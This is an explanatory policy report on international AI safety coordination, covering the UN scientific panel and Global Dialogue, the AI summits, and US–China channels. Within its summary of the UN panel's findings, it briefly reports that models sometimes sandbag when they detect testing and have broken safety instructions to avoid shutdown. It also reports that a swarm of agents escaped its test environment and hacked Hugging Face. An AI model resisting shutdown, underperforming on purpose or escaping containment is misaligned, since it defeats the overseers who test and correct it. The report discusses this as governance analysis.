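# Does international AI safety coordination depend on multilateral forums?

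## What is coordinated on AI safety, and through which channels

International coordination on AI safety is the work that governments, companies and researchers in different countries do together to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. They share evidence about risks, compare ways of testing AI models, warn one another of accidents and attacks, and sometimes agree to limit their own actions. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Few companies can build one, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that the firms that make the models and the chips are overwhelmingly in the United States and China.

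In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. Seven months later it agreed with China to hold government talks on AI risks and to open a line for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping met him the same day and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

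The country where most frontier developers work is therefore rejecting global governance of AI while it builds a safety channel with its main rival. How much this rejection hinders safety coordination depends on how much of that coordination needs a forum open to many states.

It is also possible that no channel will produce much coordination, which is roughly Chatham House's view. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by international agreement when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Durable governance may then come only after a crisis. The September agreement is weak evidence against the most pessimistic reading of this argument, because the two governments promised only to talk, which requires neither the constraints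 nor the inspections that Chatham House expects them to refuse.

### Four tasks

**Shared evidence** means a common account of what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. The clearest example is the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its 2026 edition in February (Just Security, *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, 2026). Such a report doesn't bind governments, but it gives them a starting point for negotiation, which matters because governments that disagree about the size of a risk rarely agree on what to do about it.

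**Common test methods and standards** let one country use another's results. If two agencies test whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but only one gives the model web access, their scores cannot be compared. An exchange of methods can be informal. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A standard is more demanding because it fixes the method in a document that others can use to check a developer's work.

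**Incident warnings** tell another party that something serious has happened or is under way. One likely trigger is an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, breaking into websites in the other country. The technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo gave that example in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said that before warnings can be sent, each government needs a domestic system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments need an agreed threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the line. Governments depend on company reports because the information starts inside the companies.

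Warning other governments about a harm is different from responding to it jointly, as the Grok case shows. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including minors, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network. xAI then blocked the images only in jurisdictions where they were illegal. Just Security blames this on a lack of diplomatic channels for rapid response and proposes that governments commit to notifying each other of such harms. But by its own account the major jurisdictions reacted within days. Regulators already knew about the images but had no common rule to apply and no power outside their own territory, so a faster warning would have changed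 little. Early warning could matter a great deal in a cyber intrusion that the victim has not yet noticed.

**Commitments of restraint** are promises not to do something, or not to do it without safeguards. In Peru in November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, as the Los Angeles Times describes in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Restraint is the hardest of the four to obtain, because each side gives something up and must trust that the other has done the same. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. No one yet has a credible way to verify what a developer says about its training runs or its models' abilities. Restraint also needs wider participation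 than a warning, which can be useful between just two governments, because a pledge loses value with every capable developer outside it.

### The channels

The political scientist John Ruggie defined multilateralism as the coordination of relations among three or more states under general principles of conduct. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) applies that definition to AI and distinguishes multilateralism from bilateral diplomacy and from small coalitions of chosen partners. In this report, a **multilateral forum** is a standing body or recurring meeting in which many states take part under common rules. All 193 UN members have a seat and a vote in the General Assembly, while the host government decides whom to invite to an AI summit. Companies and campaign groups often attend both, but Natorski finds that states keep the decisive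 say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation. The results are mostly soft law, which has political weight but no legal force.

Forums of this kind decide by vote or by consensus, and both methods have drawbacks. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). Western countries objected in particular to its passages on sharing technology. A majority can adopt a text despite such objections, but the text does not bind the countries that voted against it. Consensus avoids open defeat, but Chatham House warns that it can weaken a document to what the least willing member will accept.

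A **bilateral channel** is an arrangement for talks or notification between two governments. Either side can block a decision or let the arrangement lapse. It is legally binding only if they make it a treaty; otherwise it depends on each side keeping its word. The two sides may also describe it differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official announcements from September. The White House wrote of "SI incidents" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents" and an exchange "in" November. A country can also build a wider network from bilateral ties. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

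In a **technical network**, specialist agencies from several countries work together directly, without a treaty. The main one for AI links government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (below, the Network). The member agencies decide on joint work among themselves, and the methods they publish are not binding. Just Security proposes that the institutes, joined by China, accept a binding duty to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of any AI harm that crosses a border.

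A **standards body** publishes technical specifications. The best known, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), admits one national standards organisation per country. Experts, many of them company employees, draft the text, and the national members vote on it. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it, so a standard can become binding even though no parliament debated its text.

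AI developers work on common safety practices through an **industry body**, the Frontier Model Forum. Firms decide which firms to admit and what to share, and governments have no vote. The Forum's rules apply to members only as far as they have agreed to them, and do not cover other developers. xAI, for example, did not join the developers that gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in 2023. According to Just Security, the Forum emerged from that process.

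**Unofficial dialogue**, which diplomats call Track 2, brings together researchers, former officials and institutes from different countries who do not speak for their governments. The organisers choose the participants, who sign any joint statement in their own names. The dialogue does not commit any state to anything. Officials can listen to ideas tried out there and disown them later without consequence.

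Some arrangements fit none of these types neatly. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition of selected governments, focuses on supply-chain security and economic advantage. It is wider than a bilateral channel and much narrower than the UN. The European Union is the only body named here that can make law that binds companies in its market, but its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers meet their legal duties on transparency, safety and security, is voluntary.

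### Leaving a forum, or staying and doing less

A state withdraws from a body when it formally leaves, or when it stops both participating in the body and funding it. The US departure from the World Health Organization (WHO) is an example. A state reduces its engagement when it remains a member, or eligible, but votes against decisions, declines to sign, sends less senior officials or pays less.

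The United States has reduced its engagement with the UN scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*), but the United States later requested a recorded vote on the appointment of its 40 members and voted no. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless sit on the panel (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the United States keeps its seat in the Assembly.

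A government that votes against an international body can cut off only some of the information that body uses. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), published by the United Nations, describes the panel's job as synthesising and analysing existing research. American universities and companies publish a great deal of that research, and the panel can read it even if the State Department objects. But if a US agency tests a model before release and doesn't publish the results, the panel can get them only if the government volunteers them, which is unlikely when that government calls the panel an overreach.

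Formal exit ends a state's duty to report to the body and its right to receive other members' reports. It also removes the state's officials from the working groups where members share much of their technical news. Rejoining usually takes a new political decision, whereas a member that has been voting no can vote yes at the next meeting. Membership is still a weak indicator by itself, because a state that keeps its seat but shares nothing gives other members no more warning than one that has left.

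### The main bodies and agreements since 2023

| Date | Body or agreement | Channel | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Industry body | Association of frontier developers for common safety practices |
| October 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Unofficial dialogue | Meetings of Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, UK | Multilateral forum | First in a series; later hosts were Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) |
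| November 2023 | UK and US AI safety institutes | Members of the technical network | Now the AI Security Institute (UK) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) |
| 2024 | US–China talks in Switzerland | Bilateral channel | Government talks on AI risk, followed in November by the nuclear accord in Peru |
| November 2024 | The Network | Technical network | Joint work of government AI safety institutes, renamed in December 2025 |
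| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Expert report tied to the summits | First full edition; the second followed in February 2026 |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | EU regulation | Voluntary guide to developers' duties under the EU's AI Act |
| August 2025 | UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Multilateral forum | 40 experts who report yearly, and a meeting of states to discuss policy |
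| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Bilateral channel | Talks on risks and benefits, and an agreed line for serious incidents |
| November 2026 | Russian-drafted UN resolution on AI | Multilateral forum | Passed in committee; the full Assembly takes it up in December |

### How to tell whether a channel works

Frequent meetings are poor evidence of coordination. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles but found no comprehensive and representative global framework. Natorski writes that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant collaborations. Judging a channel requires knowing who takes part, what passes through it, what it has produced and what has interrupted it.

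Participation means involving the parties that hold the relevant knowledge or control the relevant systems. A forum of 150 governments that included no frontier developer's home state could still write sound principles, but it would learn little about unreleased models. Channels may carry published papers, confidential test results or urgent warnings, and a channel that suits one of these may be useless for another.

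Announcements are most misleading about what coordination has actually produced. After the Shenzhen meeting, China's foreign ministry reported that both presidents had called for cooperation on AI, but it described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Governments that agree to set up a line for reporting AI incidents have committed to warn each other, but there is no evidence that they do so until one of them sends a message over it.

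The interruption of the US–China talks suggests that a channel depends on continued political interest. The talks, which began in Switzerland, had the backing of both presidents, and Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue them. He told the Los Angeles Times that the new administration did not seem particularly interested. Interest returned in the spring of 2026, when the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

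## The UN's AI panel and dialogue, opposed by the United States

On 7 January 2026 President Trump instructed US agencies to leave 66 international bodies, 35 of them outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all. The list resulted from a review of US memberships and treaties that he ordered in February 2025. The review continues, so more withdrawals may follow.

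In Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), the legal scholar Jean Galbraith explains that the memorandum tells officials to pursue withdrawal but is not itself a formal withdrawal. For UN entities, it defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The United States has no separate membership in most of these entities. It can skip their meetings and stop voluntary payments, but it still owes the UN its regular dues, on which it is far behind. Galbraith adds that the administration had already pulled back from some of the bodies, and that a later president could rejoin any that survive.

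### What the withdrawal touched

A few of the 66 bodies have some connection to AI or cyber security. Trump left the main AI bodies off the list.

| Body | On the list? | Connection to AI or cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Yes | Helps governments build up their cyber defences |
| Freedom Online Coalition | Yes | Group of governments that promotes human rights online |
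| European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats | Yes | Studies hostile acts short of war, such as cyberattacks and disinformation |
| UN University | Yes | Employs three people who help the UN's AI panel with drafting and editing |
| UN System Chief Executives Board | Yes | Brings together the heads of UN agencies to coordinate their work |
| UN Conference on Trade and Development | Yes | Tracks which countries take part in AI governance |
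| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | No | Maintains a database of AI incidents |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | No | The UN's telecommunications agency, which also sets technical standards |
| The Network | No | Links government AI safety institutes |
| The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue | No | Assess evidence on AI and discuss policy |

The withdrawal itself affected very little AI safety work, because none of the bodies on the list tests frontier models, writes safety standards for them or passes on warnings of AI incidents.

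Its closest link to such work is UN University. The three staff members there answer to the AI panel for the content of their work and to the university only for administration. They later helped with the report the panel published in July. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and other support. It does not list the US government as a donor.

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise is probably the more serious loss, since AI makes attacks cheaper and governments with weak defences are the easiest targets. But earlier cuts were deeper. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) lists the closure of the US Agency for International Development, which had run most American digital aid, and the dismissal in July 2025 of diplomats and experts from the State Department's cyber bureau. Neither cut required the United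 States to leave a forum.

The memorandum did cover the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which, like the AI panel, assesses published research for governments. The AI panel had no members when Trump signed the memorandum. The United States opposed the panel in a General Assembly vote five weeks later.

### How the panel and the Dialogue work

UN member states committed to the AI panel and dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly set the terms for both bodies in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which the United States let pass without a vote. The same morning, according to the United Nations, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. It openly opposed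 the AI bodies only later.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The Secretary-General proposed them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Each serves in a personal capacity and has promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel must produce a summary report every year and may add shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it.

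The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political half of the arrangement, is a yearly meeting where governments discuss cooperation and compare their practices, and where the panel presents its findings. Every state can participate on equal terms, and companies, researchers and campaign groups can also take part. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first round, which opened with a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*.

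Of the four tasks, this design is best suited to providing shared evidence. The Dialogue could in time also help governments agree on common methods or on restraint, but the panel does not test models, and neither body runs a channel for incident warnings. The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military matters, so they cannot take up the agreement between the United States and China to keep AI out of nuclear command, or any similar promise about weapons.

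### The American objection and the replies

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom its delegate linked to a large state-owned bank.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the American case. The US delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She also argued that AI will decide economic and strategic competition in this century, so the UN should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle AI.

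The objection to regulation applies poorly to the panel, which may only summarise research. It applies somewhat better to the Dialogue, because discussion there can lead to common principles that governments may later cite as a reason for binding rules. The argument from competition is more consistent, because a government that believes it leads in a decisive technology has little reason to let its rivals help write the rules. That explains why the United States would refuse a treaty, but not why it would oppose a report based on published research that rivals can already read.

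Supporters backed the panel for different reasons. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, wanted a framework that guarantees developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In UN usage, capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. The European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, all close US allies, joined its statement despite US opposition to the panel. The United Kingdom said that trust in the panel would depend on its rigour, and urged the members to publish their rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreement.

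On the same afternoon, without a vote, the Assembly appointed Paul Hanna, an American, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system. The United States was opposing one UN activity while remaining active in the organisation.

### What the panel produced

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its members broadly agree with the text, but none has to endorse every point.

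The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability by deliberately underperforming. One promising countermeasure is for outside evaluators to train a program on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest, but this requires deeper access than the makers of closed models usually give.

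The panel also finds a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In the laboratory, some models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel is less certain about biological and chemical weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but the panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood.

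Its figures on concentration are directly relevant to American participation. The United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China holds 15 per cent. Of the notable AI models produced in 2025, 59 came from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. Private firms made 91 per cent of them. Much of the unpublished knowledge about frontier models therefore belongs to American companies.

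The panel used material published by AI companies despite US opposition. Its references include Anthropic's technical report on the Mythos model, the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and measurements by METR and Epoch AI, two research groups that track what AI systems can do. US support might have brought the panel more money and given its findings more weight in Washington, but it would not by itself have given the panel access to confidential test results.

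The panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, which is led by Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Despite this overlap, the panel adds permanence and wider coverage of the world's languages. It calls itself the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI. It also reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. In one medical case, a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A developer that tests its safeguards mainly in English will miss such failures, and the governments of the people affected have the most reason to raise them. The underlying studies did not need a UN panel, but the panel brought them to governments that might never have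 read them.

The panel's slowness is a greater weakness. The panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The shorter briefs are meant to help the panel keep up. In September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel used one to describe a July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months is quick for a scientific body, but a warning has to arrive in time for others to protect themselves.

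### The Geneva session

The first full session of the Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, though accounts of its size differ. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On either count, most countries attended, five months after the United States had called the process an overreach.

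Many of the countries had not participated on this scale before. The panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The difference matters because governments decide what the Dialogue does next. Their preference is probably practical, since a government whose country has no frontier developer and few specialists cannot inspect an advanced model, let alone restrain its maker, but it can ask for computing power, training and access.

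Governments also disagreed with each other. The legal scholars compared the statements made in Geneva and found no mention of human rights in those from Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. Many speakers asked for some coordination of regulation, but the scholars found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. The scholars think universal access to the technology is the only recurring theme that could lead to real commitments.

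The two co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN's digital office sets out in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
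- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of this commits a government to test a model, report an incident or hold back a system, and the four areas of agreement contain no bans. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners wanted the summary to include prohibitions, including bans on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

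The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the panel's first full annual report as its starting point. The session's co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities for international AI governance, which is harder than summarising a debate.

### Who took part from the United States

The panel has two American members, Kumar and Palmer, despite their government's vote against it, and two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. Because members don't represent governments, the State Department could neither recall nor instruct the Americans.

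Technology companies attended the Geneva session. Later, on 23 September, the heads of two American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported that month. The briefing did not require their governments to agree on anything. But companies choose what to disclose in a briefing, so governments gain no more control over the evidence than they had before.

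The attendance totals for Geneva do not show whether the United States sent a delegation, but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke at the Security Council meeting. France, which held the Council's presidency, had called the meeting. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, a policy institute at New York University, describes it as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

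The meeting made it somewhat harder for the United States to maintain its February position that the UN should concentrate on peace and security. France argued that AI is a peace and security matter because it makes expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry easier to obtain for harmful ends. Kratsios accepted discussion but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington risks little by discussing AI in the Security Council, where it can veto any binding decision, whereas in the General Assembly it has one vote among 193.

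Interest among other governments has grown quickly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier. The speeches show concern, but they did not produce a new warning system or test.

### Does American absence hand influence to China?

Okolo argues that international AI safety coordination does depend on multilateral forums. In July 2024, China secured a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building with more than 140 co-sponsors. It has since held workshops for participants from over 40 countries, set up a group of friendly states that meets regularly at the UN, and announced AI projects for agriculture in Kenya and Nigeria. The Nigerian government has expressed support for China's governance initiatives. Meanwhile, American programmes have closed or lost their staff. Okolo warns that Chinese investment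 could come with rules that concentrate data in government ministries and leave little room for independent audits.

The Geneva session offers some support for this view. Governments put capacity-building first, as China had asked the panel to do in February, and two of the four areas of agreement focus on it. China also favours the UN as the main channel for governing AI, which suits the many states excluded from smaller groups. An American delegation that rejects the whole process can do little to change its priorities.

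But China did not take over either body. The panel's co-chairs came from Canada and the Philippines, and the Dialogue's came from El Salvador and Estonia. The governments that funded the panel are all American allies. The co-chairs' summary calls for respect for human rights, which the statement by the Group of 77 and China had left out. Capacity-building is popular because poorer countries want it, and they would probably have put it first even if an American delegation had attended.

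Much of Okolo's evidence also concerns aid and markets. African researchers are turning to the Chinese model DeepSeek because it costs less than American alternatives. A friendlier US vote at the UN would not change the price. Washington could also offer computing power, training for auditors or cheap open models without endorsing the panel, and Okolo recommends measures of this kind. China does gain influence when researchers adopt its models, but that influence comes mainly from what the two countries offer outside the forum.

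In July 2025 China also proposed its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. It is unclear how far the plan has advanced. The proposal is evidence that China wants to lead such an organization, but not that other countries have followed its lead.

The shift matters less for safety coordination than for trade or diplomacy. China cannot use a majority in the General Assembly to obtain test results from an American laboratory. But it can help decide which questions the UN spends its time on, and more time on access to technology leaves less for incident warnings or the control of autonomous systems.

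### Does universality yield only the lowest common denominator?

Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue's breadth gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder, so it may be able to agree only on what nobody opposes. At the start of the year, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij 2026) had called for an "action-orientated" process. By September, de Mooij credited the first round with the more modest results of setting up the process, testing its format and finding areas of broad agreement.

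The four areas of agreement largely bear him out, since they are so general that a government could accept them all and change nothing. But the co-chairs did include a passage on human rights, which they would probably have dropped if they had kept only what appeared in every national statement. They had more freedom than negotiators because they were recording what they had observed and did not need every government to approve the wording. Their successors are supposed to find common understandings in May 2027, when a single determined government could do more to weaken the text.

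The objection does not apply to the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, because experts wrote it without having to clear each sentence with a government. It contains findings that neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to volunteer, such as the weakness of tests that developers design for themselves. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks that cross borders, and it has an interest in claiming a large role for the UN. But it calls a UN platform for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists only "one promising option", alongside the summits, standards bodies, the Network and the Frontier Model Forum, each of which it considers partial and ad hoc.

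Even a rule weak enough for nearly every state to accept can be useful. De Mooij writes that child protection stood out as a theme in Geneva, and almost no government will defend AI-generated images of child abuse. In the Grok case, xAI blocked the images only where they were already illegal. If nearly every state adopted a minimum rule, a company would have fewer places where such images are legal. Wide adoption helps because the harm can continue from any country without the rule.

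Frontier model testing is different because only a few states have developers to test, and a method that 193 governments can accept may be too vague for two laboratories to compare their results. American participation would not remove this difficulty. If agreement is limited to what the least willing member will accept, a United States that returned with its present views would probably weaken the text further, although it would also bring the experts and companies that the subject requires.

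## The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

The AI summits started much smaller than the UN process. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier models. At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, 87 countries endorsed the final declaration, which did not contain the word "safety". The United States signed at Bletchley Park, refused to sign in Paris and signed again in New Delhi, so comparing the summits helps to show how much difference an American signature makes.

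The change is visible in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris, and the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 58 | 87 |
| Organisations | EU | EU, African Union Commission | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |
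| United States | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Severe risks | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | None named | None named |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The governments at Bletchley Park saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, which could differ between countries.

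Even with strong American support for the summit, fewer governments took part in planning safety tests than in describing the risks. On the second day, ten countries and the EU discussed testing with developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in the group. Testing requires the developer's cooperation, and a government that worries about its companies' secrets is unlikely to offer a rival the same access.

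A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit and announced a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio. The report became the International AI Safety Report.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 followed much the same agenda. Delegates received Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim edition of the report, and AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

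### Two refusals in Paris

The French hosts called their February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it a much wider subject. The priorities of those who signed its joint statement included access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment. They gave safety one short paragraph, praising the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noting the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they named were to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

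The summit's new projects followed the same priorities. Governments launched a platform for public-interest AI and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, but none of these projects tests frontier models.

Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the list of signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

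The American reasons have to be inferred. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also criticised European regulation and warned against technology deals with authoritarian governments. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best for British people’* cites reports that the United States objected to wording that included "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". These words have little to do with severe risks.

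LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* reported a Downing Street spokesman as saying that Britain refused to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. He denied that the decision was about the United States. Vallance (2025) gave the same reasons two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated them in a letter that July and added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

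Britain wanted more on national security in the Paris statement, while the United States seems to have disliked the social aims and the prospect of regulation. Britain's complaint was fair, since the statement has nothing on national security. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which also has nothing on national security and is no clearer about global governance. Both times, Britain made the same choice as the United States. Two cases are too few to show that Britain was following the United States, but they make its stated reason less convincing.

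### What changed after Paris

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in the months after the summit. The institutes' priorities also changed, according to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The British institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had promised in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation. The American institute took on the task of guarding US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

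Britain continued to cooperate internationally. Kraus lists a new agreement between the British and Canadian institutes and a first AI dialogue between Britain and China, and notes that several institutes were testing for AI threats together. Britain also kept providing staff for the International AI Safety Report. In June 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was still working through the summits, the G7, the UN and partner institutes (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

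The United States pulled back further but did not end cooperation with its allies. A senior State Department official said in June 2026 that the administration opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The US and British institutes both still belong to the Network. Refusing to sign the Paris statement did not by itself end any of this cooperation, because the statement had not created or funded it.

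### What the United States signed in New Delhi

The American delegation repeated much the same message in New Delhi. Its head, Michael Kratsios, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). On 20 February he told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Common Dreams concluded that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration.

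The published list of endorsing countries includes the United States, which had voted against the UN panel's members nine days earlier. It also includes China, Russia and Iran. The total varies between accounts, probably because governments were still joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February, while Brookings later reported 91 countries and organisations.

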